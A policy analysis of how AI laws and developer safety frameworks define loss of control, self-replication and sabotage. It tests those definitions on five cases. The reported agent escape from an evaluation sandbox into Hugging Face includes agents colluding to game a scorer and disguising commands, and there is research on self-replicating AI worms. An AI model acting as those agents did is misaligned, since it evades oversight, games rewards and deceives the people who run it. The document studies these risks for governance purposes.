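The voluntary and legal documents use different definitions and cover different models. Under SB 53, a risk can be catastrophic if it threatens more than 50 people, whereas Anthropic uses the word in its voluntary policy for dangers such as threats to human existence. OpenAI's compliance framework covers models that meet the laws' definitions, which are based partly on computing power thresholds, while its Preparedness Framework does not depend on such thresholds. Anthropic also wants to keep its voluntary policy focused on its most central measures rather than expand it to cover every legal duty.

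Another possible reason, which neither company gives, is that SB 53 penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework, so an ambitious promise is safer in a different document. Anthropic's voluntary policy contains goals that the company describes as "not hard commitments", and recommendations for the whole industry that it says it cannot commit to alone. Voluntary documents still carry some legal risk, because SB 53 also penalises materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

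OpenAI requires a model covered by both of its documents to satisfy both before release. In some cases, OpenAI's compliance framework applies to models used only inside the company, for risks from "circumventing oversight mechanisms", a phrase from SB 53. Under Anthropic's voluntary policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead with a model, and the company explains its reasoning in Risk Reports every three to six months. Anthropic's compliance framework contains the tiers the company uses to assess the risks covered by law.

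When Anthropic announced its compliance framework, it wrote that SB 53 ensures that companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". That is true of compliance frameworks, but the replication thresholds that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI dropped were all in voluntary ones. If OpenAI removed a threshold from its Frontier Governance Framework today, it would have to publish and justify the change, but SB 53 would probably not require it to do either for the Preparedness Framework. California's Attorney General could argue that both documents count as OpenAI's framework under the act, since OpenAI writes that they "together describe" its practices, but OpenAI has named only the Frontier Governance Framework.

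### OpenAI's wording and its legal sources

OpenAI defines loss of control in its list of risks and again, a little differently, in the introduction to its tiers.

| Element | Legal source | OpenAI's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Core meaning | Code: humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | The same in substance, in both places |
| Evasion | SB 53: the model evades "the control of its frontier developer or user" | List of risks: includes "evading the controls of a model developer or user". Introduction to the tiers: evasion is a possible result |
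| Crimes | SB 53: separate from evasion; conduct without meaningful human oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft | List of risks: part of loss of control; "autonomous conduct" that would be one of the same crimes |
| Causes | Code: eight possible sources, including self-replication | Introduction to the tiers: four, two of them about self-improvement |
| Scale of harm | SB 53: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, as examples of severe harm |

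The term "controls" in OpenAI's framework may cover more than "control" in SB 53. Control of a model is the power to direct or stop it, but controls can also be particular safeguards, such as a filter on the websites an agent may visit. An agent that gets past the filter has evaded one of its developer's controls, even if the developer can still shut it down. But OpenAI's framework deals only with risks of severe harm, so a harmless bypass would not fall under it on its own.

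The place of evasion in the definition could also affect borderline cases. If an agent disables one of its two shutdown systems and the other still works, the case fits the wording in the list of risks because the agent has evaded a control. But it does not fit the introduction to the tiers, where evasion results from people losing the ability to shut the agent down, because they never lost that ability.

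OpenAI's examples of severe harm include deaths but not serious injuries. The omission is probably loose drafting, since the framework says elsewhere that it covers catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them, and OpenAI's paraphrase cannot narrow the statute.

The list of causes departs furthest from the Code. OpenAI keeps misalignment with human intent or values, self-improvement and deception, but drops self-replication, self-reasoning, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking. It also lists "autonomous self-improvement", apparently a shortened version of the Code's last item, which covers a model that autonomously creates or improves AI systems. The shortened version leaves out a model that trains a different successor and covers only a model that improves itself, which is already on the list.

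This does not show that OpenAI has broken the Code. The Code says only that loss of control "may emerge" from the eight sources, and the full framework behind OpenAI's public summary may include them all. SB 53 does not mention self-replication, so omitting it does not conflict with that act.

But OpenAI's choice of causes closely follows its own priorities. Self-improvement, which appears twice among the causes, is a Tracked Category in the Preparedness Framework, while autonomous replication and adaptation is only a Research Category. The April 2025 demotion of autonomous replication therefore seems to have carried over into a document that OpenAI wrote for regulators.

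### OpenAI's three tiers for loss of control

OpenAI bases its tiers on how autonomous a model is, how well it can deceive, and whether it could take unauthorised action.

| Tier | Ability to do complex work | Ability to hide its actions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, but falls well short of experts | Deceives only in narrow scenarios, with heavy prompting | Completes well-defined coding tasks; may subtly underperform when told to |
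| 2 | Roughly equals a human expert on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably evades many methods of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning | Inserts flaws in software that survive expert review; exploits gaps in monitoring if it has an incentive |
| 3 | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control | Carries out detailed plans undetected; can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures" |

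The last example is the only trace of replication. Obtaining resources and overcoming resistance were part of the older idea of autonomous replication and adaptation. "Expand capacity" could mean starting more copies or renting faster chips for a single copy.

The phrase is also only an example, so a model could reach tier 3 without this ability. A model could also have much of this ability and still be below tier 3. Suppose thieves publish the weights of a model that programs fairly well but is bad at deception. Its copies rent servers from small hosting companies that make few checks, pay with money from online work, and start new copies faster than the companies close the old ones. This model would be hard to remove, but it would not surpass the best experts or defeat close monitoring. It would probably be in tier 1 under OpenAI's descriptions.

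OpenAI could answer that such a model would not last, because surviving a determined effort to remove it takes the same skills as expert work. Evidence in the International AI Safety Report gives this some support, since models still struggle with long sequences of steps and unexpected obstacles. But it is an assumption that these abilities develop together, and a separate replication test would be one way to check it.

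OpenAI says the tiers "remain exploratory and may evolve substantially", except where they concern self-improvement. Nothing in the Code or SB 53 stops OpenAI from revising them. Calling the tiers exploratory makes enforcement harder, because the Attorney General would have to show that OpenAI had failed to follow tiers it had openly described as provisional. OpenAI lists no safeguards for the tiers, but promises to fit its safeguards to each model's capabilities and to how people will use it.

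The tiers contain no numbers, although the Code requires them to be measurable. OpenAI writes that it decides in advance which test scores would suggest that a model has reached a new tier, but the framework does not give the scores or name the tests for loss of control. As a precaution, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, and it regards the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

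OpenAI writes in its framework that it "may" seek input from external experts, who may include independent evaluators, whereas the Code requires independent evaluation in most cases.

OpenAI's framework has kept more of its protection against self-exfiltration than against self-replication, although it uses neither term. In its section on insider threats, OpenAI says it runs models in sandboxes, as the Code specifies, and restricts outgoing data by default. These measures do not depend on a model's tier, so they should apply even if OpenAI never tests for self-copying.

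### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic says its compliance framework covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and "the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control". The framework sets tiers for these risks and describes how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to incidents. A summary updated on July 23 adds harmful manipulation (Anthropic, 2026), so the framework now covers all four risks that every signatory of the EU's Code must assess. SB 53 does not mention manipulation, so the Code is the more likely reason for including it.

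Neither summary defines loss of control or mentions self-replication. These omissions are weak evidence of what the tiers measure, because a summary of that length would also have left out OpenAI's one reference to acquiring resources. The pairing of loss of control with sabotage is better evidence.

In a pilot report on its summer 2025 models, Anthropic (2025) used "sabotage risk" to mean the danger that a model's autonomous actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic expected loss of control to result from sabotage, but considered loss of control a somewhat narrower set of outcomes. For example, a model that secretly falsified safety research could be committing sabotage even if the company could still shut it down.

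On this view, replication matters when it is a step towards catastrophe. A model that uploaded its weights so that it could later attack a power grid would be committing sabotage, but a model that started a spare copy and left it idle might not be, even if its developer had lost control as the Code defines it. In a dispute about SB 53, the act's own definition would apply, and Anthropic did not write its definitions to interpret a statute.

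The legal duties seem to have widened the range of risks for which Anthropic sets tiers. Its compliance framework assesses cyber offence, one of the Code's four risks, but its voluntary policy has no separate threshold for it. Anthropic also says it studies "autonomous capabilities", which could include replication, outside the thresholds of its voluntary policy, but it gives no threshold for them in that summary.

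### METR's example for a hypothetical developer

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for a compliance framework that any developer can copy. It is written in the voice of an imaginary company, with promises about what "we" will test. It contains two drafts, dated August 13 and November 18, 2025. The November draft adds material from SB 53, such as reports on the risks of using models internally.

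Unlike OpenAI, METR repeats the Code's definition of loss of control with all eight sources, including self-replication. It also lists self-replication among the capabilities a developer considers when looking for further risks. Yet the August draft has no replication tier. It has one tier for AI research and one for sabotage:

- A model reaches the research tier if it can complete, half the time, machine learning projects that take human experts at least eight hours, or if it more than doubles the speed of researchers' work.
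- A model reaches the sabotage tier if it could cause any of five outcomes inside an AI company. They include self-exfiltration and "persistent rogue internal deployments".

A rogue internal deployment is a copy of a model that runs on the developer's own computers without permission. The model has replicated itself without taking its weights outside the company, so defences that only watch for large outgoing transfers would miss it. The copy might also use the company's chips, so it would not have to pay for computing. OpenAI does not mention this possibility in its tiers, though a model that hid such a copy from monitoring would show some of the abilities in tiers 2 and 3.

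Before developing a model that reaches METR's research tier, a company would need protection against self-exfiltration and security strong enough to stop most malicious attackers from stealing the weights. In the November draft, a model that could run multi-day cyberattacks would need security against both sophisticated state attackers and self-exfiltration.

METR's template also covers loss of control without a tier for replication, and METR does not sell AI models. This makes it less likely that a developer would leave out such a tier only to avoid an awkward test. The template is not strong evidence of what METR thinks best, since METR states that it does not represent its recommendations. But it shows how a company could keep self-replication in its definition and guard against self-exfiltration without ever running a replication test.

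### Sabotage in Anthropic's voluntary policy

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Version 3.4 followed on July 8. Anthropic now lists four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for automated research, and one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. Anthropic called the last threshold "High-stakes sabotage opportunities" in version 3.0 and has since renamed it without changing its description.

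The misalignment threshold applies to models that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to act alone and deceive. The models must also plausibly be able to carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to models used inside AI companies, where they could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety.

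Anthropic's 2023 replication threshold covered models that might escape. The current threshold mostly covers models with privileged access, and a model can cross it without being able to copy itself. Self-exfiltration could still be relevant, because nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of exfiltrated weights. But a model that was good at copying itself and had little access to anything sensitive would not cross the threshold. The threshold is lower than OpenAI's tier 3 in one respect, since it requires only "moderate" autonomy and deception instead of superhuman ability.

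The method of assessment has also changed. In 2023, a model reached Anthropic's threshold if it passed half of a short list of tasks. Anthropic now says it cannot specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their models will not carry out sabotage of this kind. The evidence could include tests of whether a model can sabotage work unnoticed, restrictions on what it can do, and signs that it does not tend to deceive users. Anthropic itself commits to describing its models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports.

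An argument can draw on more evidence than a fixed test, and fixed tests quickly become outdated. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that it had already replaced the sample tasks for autonomy in its latest evaluations. But outsiders can count the tasks a model passed more easily than they can judge whether an argument has failed. Anthropic notes that developers may disagree about what makes a good risk assessment. A replication test could form part of the argument, but the policy's threshold for misaligned systems does not require one.

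Anthropic had already moved towards reports of this kind because it was hard to measure whether a model had reached a threshold. Its previous policy required it to make a case about the risks from misaligned models once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, lists sabotage first among its threat models for autonomy and covers the model's training incentives, experience with earlier models, and tests of alignment.

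Anthropic uses the term "loss of control" in its June 2026 proposals to Congress. None of the thresholds in the voluntary policy has that name, although they cover many of the same risks.

### Google DeepMind's level for stealth

Google DeepMind has made its treatment of evasion firmer since 2025. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, described its levels for misalignment as exploratory and "intended for illustration only", and gave no explicit criteria for deciding whether the risk was acceptable. In the announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the most rigorous governance.

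Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework, the latest it lists, on April 17, 2026. This version merges misalignment with machine learning research and introduces a Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness (a model's understanding of its own circumstances). Tracked levels cover significant risks that may appear before a model reaches one of the framework's Critical Capability Levels.

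Google DeepMind now accepts the risk from a model that reaches the stealth level if two conditions are met. First, safeguards must have reduced the danger to an acceptable level, or the model must be very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. Second, security for the model's weights must be adequate, or the benefits of publishing them must outweigh the risks. The first condition applies before external release and high-risk internal use, but not to further development.

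Relying on a model's tendencies is risky at this level because much of the evidence about them comes from tests, and models with good situational awareness and stealth are the most able to recognise a test and behave well during it. Google DeepMind can also look at how it trained the model and what happens in real use, but it would need to rely heavily on that other evidence.

The four domains in version 3.1 are close to the four risks in the EU's Code. Three are the same, and the fourth is machine learning research and misalignment, where the Code has loss of control. The framework also now sets out a process that runs from identifying risks to deciding whether they are acceptable, much as the Code does, so it now resembles a compliance document. Version 3.1 does not restore the Autonomy domain that Google DeepMind removed in February 2025.

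Google DeepMind still makes these judgements largely on its own. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter commentary, welcomes the tracked levels but criticises the new governance section as thin and finds little accountability to outsiders. That criticism applies fairly strongly to the stealth level, where much depends on how the company interprets ambiguous evidence.

### The rewriting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

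In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI had found that its upcoming Astra system might have reached the critical level for cybersecurity. Another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

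Axios wrote that most of the framework dated to 2023, but the framework has treated replication as a Research Category since April 2025. Axios gave no publication date for the rewrite and did not report any decision about replication.

The other changes that OpenAI announced concern control during development and include stronger monitoring, earlier safeguards, and more computing power for research into how its systems reason and act. These could help OpenAI notice a model that was trying to copy itself, even if the company never tracks replication as a capability again, but they would do less about a copy that had already escaped the company's control.

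If OpenAI promoted replication to a Tracked Category, it would probably have to revise its compliance framework too, since it has committed to keeping that document in line with its policies for complying with SB 53 and the Code. It would then have to publish a justification for any material change. SB 53 would not require OpenAI to explain a decision to leave replication where it is.

Bengio and colleagues write that in 2025 several developers added sections on harmful manipulation, misalignment, and autonomous replication and adaptation. Both this and the account of developers dropping replication can be true, since OpenAI's April 2025 framework demoted replication but also gave it its own entry.

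### xAI, Meta and published test results

A threshold for loss of control does not help much if the developer does not act on it. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that the loss-of-control mitigations of xAI, the developer of Grok, did not correspond to the threshold it had set. The safeguards in Grok 4, xAI's latest model at the time, mainly addressed biological and chemical risks. The institute found no public safety framework for three other companies.

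Meta refused to sign the Code, but if it qualifies as a large frontier developer under California's SB 53, it must still publish a framework that addresses catastrophic risk, including evasion of control.

Outsiders depend heavily on system cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI promises to publish details of its risk assessments in system cards or other reports when it launches a model. Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model family, in addition to its Risk Reports. Neither company promises to include a replication or self-exfiltration result. If a system card has no such result, readers cannot tell whether the developer skipped the test or ran it and left out the score.

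A developer could remove that doubt by stating which stages of replication it tested, what tools the model had and how many attempts the model made. The UK AI Security Institute's tasks divide replication into stages, so a developer could report progress on opening accounts or keeping a copy running without claiming that its model can complete every stage. Readers could then compare one model with the next, even if the developer had not made replication a trigger for safeguards.

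## The definitions tested on five cases

None of the four texts compared here covers all five cases below. The texts are the EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53, the AI Kill Switch Act (still a bill) and OpenAI's compliance framework. Whether a text covers a case usually depends on how much harm the model did or which models the text applies to, and only sometimes on whether the wording mentions copying or evasion.

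The table shows whether the developer would have to report each event under the Code and SB 53, whether the event would be a "covered incident" under the Kill Switch Act, and whether it would fit the definition of loss of control in OpenAI's framework. Each cell also includes the element that determines the result.

| Case | Code of Practice | SB 53 | AI Kill Switch Act | OpenAI's compliance framework |
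|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A model copies its weights to another server inside the company and harms nobody | Probably yes: the weights left secure storage | No: no injury | Probably, outside testing: unauthorised access to the weights | No: no severe harm |
| 2. OpenAI agents under test break into Hugging Face | Probably, unless the exemption for pre-release testing applies: covered model | No, according to the state: harm threshold | Doubtful: testing exemption and covered model | Fits the words on evading controls, but no severe harm |
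| 3. An openly released model spreads copies of itself | Only if the copies cause a listed harm or breach | Only if somebody is hurt; there may be no control to evade | No, if the company only publishes the weights: covered company | Fits the core definition, but only if severe harm is at stake |
| 4. A self-replicating program uses a very small model | No: computing threshold | No: computing threshold | No: cost of computing | No: it follows the laws' thresholds |
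| 5. A thief runs stolen weights | Yes: somebody took the weights | Only if somebody is hurt | Probably not: the model did not take the weights | No: the thief controls the model |

### A copy inside the company

Suppose a coding agent copies its model's weights from protected storage to an ordinary server at the same company and starts the copy there. An engineer finds the copy a week later and deletes it.

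The Code treats this as self-exfiltration even though the weights never leave the building. The five-day deadline therefore applies, unless the developer successfully disputes it on the grounds that the copy did no harm. If the second server were part of the same secure storage, the copying would matter only for the risk assessment.

Under SB 53, only the deception clause could require a report, for instance if the agent hid the copy from the company's monitoring. Under the Kill Switch Act, the result depends on whether the agent had permission to read the weights for its normal work.

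A harmless copy falls outside OpenAI's definition. The framework's sandboxes and limits on outgoing data might also not stop a transfer between two of the company's own servers.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and, between July 11 and 13, broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

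OpenAI's technical report attributes much of the activity to a research model used only inside the company, with GPT-5.6 Sol also taking part. The agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, linked it to the breach the next day and disclosed it on July 21.

OpenAI also let three outside researchers investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it, rather than trying to steal the answers.

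The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. The investigators wrote that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their remit did not cover the security failures or OpenAI's response.

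Neither investigation reported that a model had copied itself. There were so many agents because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them for the test.

#### Whether OpenAI had to report it

At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require a death, an injury or damage on a very large scale, and the attack caused none of these.

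The fourth kind, deception of the developer, comes closer to fitting. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined its conditions in July and were uncertain whether each was met. They could not yet tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

The August investigation found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, although only on a small scale. They did so because they wrongly believed the scorer would read the transcripts, but a false transcript also misleads anyone at OpenAI who relies on it. This evidence came out 16 days after Snow spoke.

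KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion in SB 53 when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The law excludes deception only in a test designed to elicit deception, and this test was meant to elicit hacking. The condition that is harder to meet, as Arnold and Llerena point out, is that the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The attack did limited damage, far short of 50 deaths.

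California's Attorney General has nevertheless announced an investigation. Senator Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That is plausible, because SB 1047 did not require an injury. But it did require an increased risk of critical harm, so the same argument might have arisen.

In the EU, OpenAI did notify the regulator, as a European Commission spokesman confirmed on July 23 (EFE, in Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*). The confirmation came three days after OpenAI had linked its agents to the breach, so the notification was within the Code's five-day limit. A stricter regulator might count the five days from July 5, when OpenAI found that agents had taken over one of its own internal services.

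The spokesman gave no details of the notification, so it is unclear whether it was a formal incident report, and the difference can matter. In September, the Commission said it knew about another OpenAI incident, involving the software library RubyGems, but had received no formal report of it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act applied at all. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable. Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release the research model, which helps its case for the exemption. That case is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released when it disclosed the attack.

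A Commission official believes the Act can apply if a model breaks out of a test and affects the EU market, according to a Euronews report summarised in Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. By October, the AI Office had asked OpenAI for detailed information about the attack but had not found a breach of the Act.

#### OpenAI's own red line

Several outside experts argued that the models had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework. A model is at that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI promises to halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

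Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said that the research model looked "awfully like" it met this description. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading of the text (Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). But Johnson also pointed out that the framework refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used in this attack may not have included the most severe kind. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models had reached the level.

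The experts have a fairly strong case on the second test, because the agents chose the target and worked out the attack themselves. It is harder to judge from outside how well Hugging Face had defended its systems.

Even if the experts are right, this red line measures hacking ability, so a model could cross it while obeying every instruction. The red line could still affect the dispute about SB 53, because it would be easier to argue that the agents' deception showed an increased catastrophic risk if a model had reached the critical level.

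#### Whether "loss of control" is the right term

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to describing the incident as a loss of human control. In a post quoted by Common Dreams, she argued that people were confusing autonomy with a badly designed reward in "a task it was directed and given access to do". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute made a similar point in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), saying that the system had done what it was told to do.

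Evidence supports part of this. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents who started looking for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that were accidentally impossible, which left an agent rewarded only for a passing score with little else to try.

But OpenAI had not given the agents access to Hugging Face or the open internet. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside the scope of their tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". A faulty reward may explain the agents' behaviour, but it does not show that anyone was directing them.

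The Code's definition depends on whether humans have reliable control, not on the model's motives. OpenAI could have ended the test at any time, and on June 27 its staff looked into an earlier alert and decided not to stop the run. During the attack, they did not know what the agents were doing. This fits a failure to direct the agents reliably, but not an inability to shut them down. Under the stricter definition in the International AI Safety Report, there was no loss of control, because OpenAI could regain control without extreme cost. It later deactivated the research model.

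Khlaaf's objection is stronger against the Kill Switch Act, whose "loss-of-control scenario" requires a model to pursue a goal its developer did not intend. OpenAI set the agents' goal if that goal was a high score, but not if breaking into Hugging Face counts as a separate goal. The Straits Times' *AI 'kill switch' Bill floated by US House lawmakers*, a Reuters report, describes the scenario as an unintended "risky action". The break-in would meet that description, but the July 13 draft requires an unintended goal.

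The agents' disguised commands might fit the bill's separate item on concealment, which does not mention goals. But the exemption for structured testing might apply, and the bill would probably not cover the research model because it had no outside users or revenue.

OpenAI's compliance framework fits the incident more easily, since it refers to evading "controls" and OpenAI says its models circumvented some. The only missing element is the severe harm. The incident also exposes a gap in the framework's tiers, which describe what one model can do, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones they could not have reached alone.

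### An open model that spreads

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a powerful model. Someone builds an agent on the model, tells the agent to spread to as many rented servers as it can pay for, and then loses interest.

The Code's most useful duty is the risk assessment before publication, because the company cannot withdraw the weights later. After publication, the company must still watch for serious incidents in the news, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a way to report them (Future of Life Institute, 2025). It may well hear about the copies this way, but it would have to report them only if they did something like break into servers instead of renting them.

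Under SB 53's control clause, only the user's control matters for downloaded weights. The agent is doing what its user asked, so it has not evaded control. If the user later tries to stop it and fails, it has, even though the copies behave exactly as before. The harm threshold would still apply.

The Kill Switch Act would not cover a company that only publishes weights, because it applies only to companies that operate the model themselves, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. If the company also sells access to the model, an order to switch off that service would not stop the agent's copies.

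OpenAI's wording fits this case better than SB 53's because it also includes the Code's broader definition. But OpenAI's framework applies only to its own models.

### A worm built on a small model

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team warned about self-replicating AI worms in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a report published on October 12, 2026. Such a worm would be malware that carries a model's weights, and the software needed to run them, from one device to the next. It would be hard to remove because there would be "no centralized point to shut off", as quoted in CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*. The researchers think small models could manage the whole process by the end of 2026.

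Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat* describes three experiments:

- A model with about 9 billion weights set up the software to run a model on eight of nine types of hardware.
- A somewhat larger model ran across 15 cheap Android TV boxes, but produced only 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. At that speed, a 500-token page takes over 20 minutes.
- In a simulated network of eight devices, a model with 744 billion weights spread to all eight in four of five trials, and to seven in the other.

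The third result comes closest to a worm, but the large model ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each device rather than copying itself. It did this through a connection that the researchers had deliberately left open. None of the other open models completed the sequence without the large model's help, so the experiments did not show a small model spreading by itself.

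Michael Bailey, who studies computer worms at Georgia Tech, called the self-replicating label "somewhat of a misnomer" in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, partly because the researchers split a model across several devices. His objection also applies to legal definitions. If 15 TV boxes together run one model, no single box holds a working copy, and it is unclear whether infecting a sixteenth would count as replication. A large model that installs a different, smaller one has not, strictly speaking, replicated itself.

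The researchers call their estimates of the worm's speed and reach rough, and a computer engineering professor who found the work unsurprising cautioned that nobody had independently verified it (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets*, 2026). Still, if a small model did spread, none of the four texts would cover it.

The model is too small to meet the definitions. On the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token of training text, training a model with 9 billion weights on 30 trillion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a sixth of the EU's threshold and a sixtieth of California's. The Kill Switch Act instead covers systems whose computing would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and does 400 trillion useful operations per second, training this model would cost a little over $2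 million. OpenAI's framework follows the laws' definitions, so it would not cover a model of this size even if OpenAI had made it.

If the large model directing the copying is above the thresholds, its developer would have to consider this use in its risk assessment under the Code, but the small model would still be outside the rules.

Even without the computing thresholds, SB 53 would not apply, because its harm threshold is too high. Anthropic's researchers modelled the worm's spread on Kimwolf, a network of over two million hijacked devices, mostly cheap TV boxes. Destroying two million boxes worth $55 each would cause $110 million in damage, just over the Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold but only about a tenth of SB 53's.

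### Stolen weights

In the last case, a thief copies a developer's unreleased weights and runs the model on private servers. The model does whatever the thief asks.

The Code covers the theft of a model's weights more clearly than any of the other cases. The developer has five days to report a theft, the same as when a model takes its own weights. But the theft may not be a loss of control under the Code, because the Code refers to "humans" without specifying which ones, and the thief is a human who can still switch the model off.

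SB 53's control clause does not cover the theft, because the developer lost control through the thief's actions, not the model's. The weapons clause could apply if it was foreseeable that a thief would use the model to help make a biological weapon, since the definition of catastrophic risk covers how a developer stores its models.

The Kill Switch Act's item on weights covers a system that gains access to its own weights, so it does not cover ordinary theft. OpenAI's framework treats theft as a security problem and includes protections for the weights, but its definition of loss of control does not cover a model that obeys the wrong person.

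### Which wording catches which case

The wording would matter more if the laws had no minimum for harm or computing power. A rule against unauthorised self-replication would then cover three cases that a rule against evading control would not: the copy inside the company, the open model that spreads and the worm. The engineer could delete the copy inside the company at once, and the open model and the worm could spread without evading any developer or user. If somebody with authority over the model tried to stop it and failed, both rules would apply.

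Only a rule against evading control would cover the Hugging Face attack. A replication test might not have given any warning of it, since the agents had to find a way out and work together, but didn't have to copy themselves.

Neither rule would cover the theft, because a person did the copying and the model did not evade control. That case needs a rule about theft, like the Code's rule on exfiltration.

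## What the divergence between law and developers' policies implies

Lawmakers kept self-replication and evasion of control on their lists of risks after the leading developers had stopped tracking them separately. This may mean that the law protects the public when companies change their minds, or that lawmakers copied an old concern and never updated it. The difference could also matter very little, either because laws and company policies do different jobs or because nobody has defined a test for the terms in the laws. More than one of these readings could be right, since they may apply to different legal texts.

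### The law as a backstop

When Anthropic announced its compliance framework, it argued that SB 53 would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments. Applied to replication, the argument is:

1. *Developers can rewrite their own policies, but they cannot rewrite the law.*

Both the EU's Code and SB 53 leave the thresholds to documents that developers write. A signatory of the Code can replace its risk tiers if it records how and why in a changelog and gives the AI Office the new version within five working days, according to the text the Future of Life Institute publishes. It can also change what it measures under "loss of control", though it cannot delete that heading from the Code.

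Lawmakers can also change their minds. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists amendments that addressed opponents' concerns by removing independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the act covers.

2. *The law names the danger that developers dropped.*

Only the EU's texts, the AI Act's recital and the Code, mention self-replication, while SB 53 covers evasion of control. The two overlap, but an agent can replicate without evading anyone's control, for example when its user tells it to start copies of itself from public weights.

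3. *If the law names a danger, developers have to assess it.*

This premise does not hold for replication, because none of the three texts requires anyone to test whether a model can copy itself. The International AI Safety Report is not binding, and the Code lets signatories assess loss of control through other scenarios. SB 53 requires large developers only to state "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risk, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

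*Conclusion: the danger stays on the agenda even if developers lose interest in it.*

This holds for loss of control, which every signatory of the Code must assess. For replication, whether it holds depends on what others choose to do. The AI Office could issue guidance that a good assessment of loss of control includes a replication test. It would not have to amend the Code, because signatories have agreed to interpret it in line with the Office's guidance.

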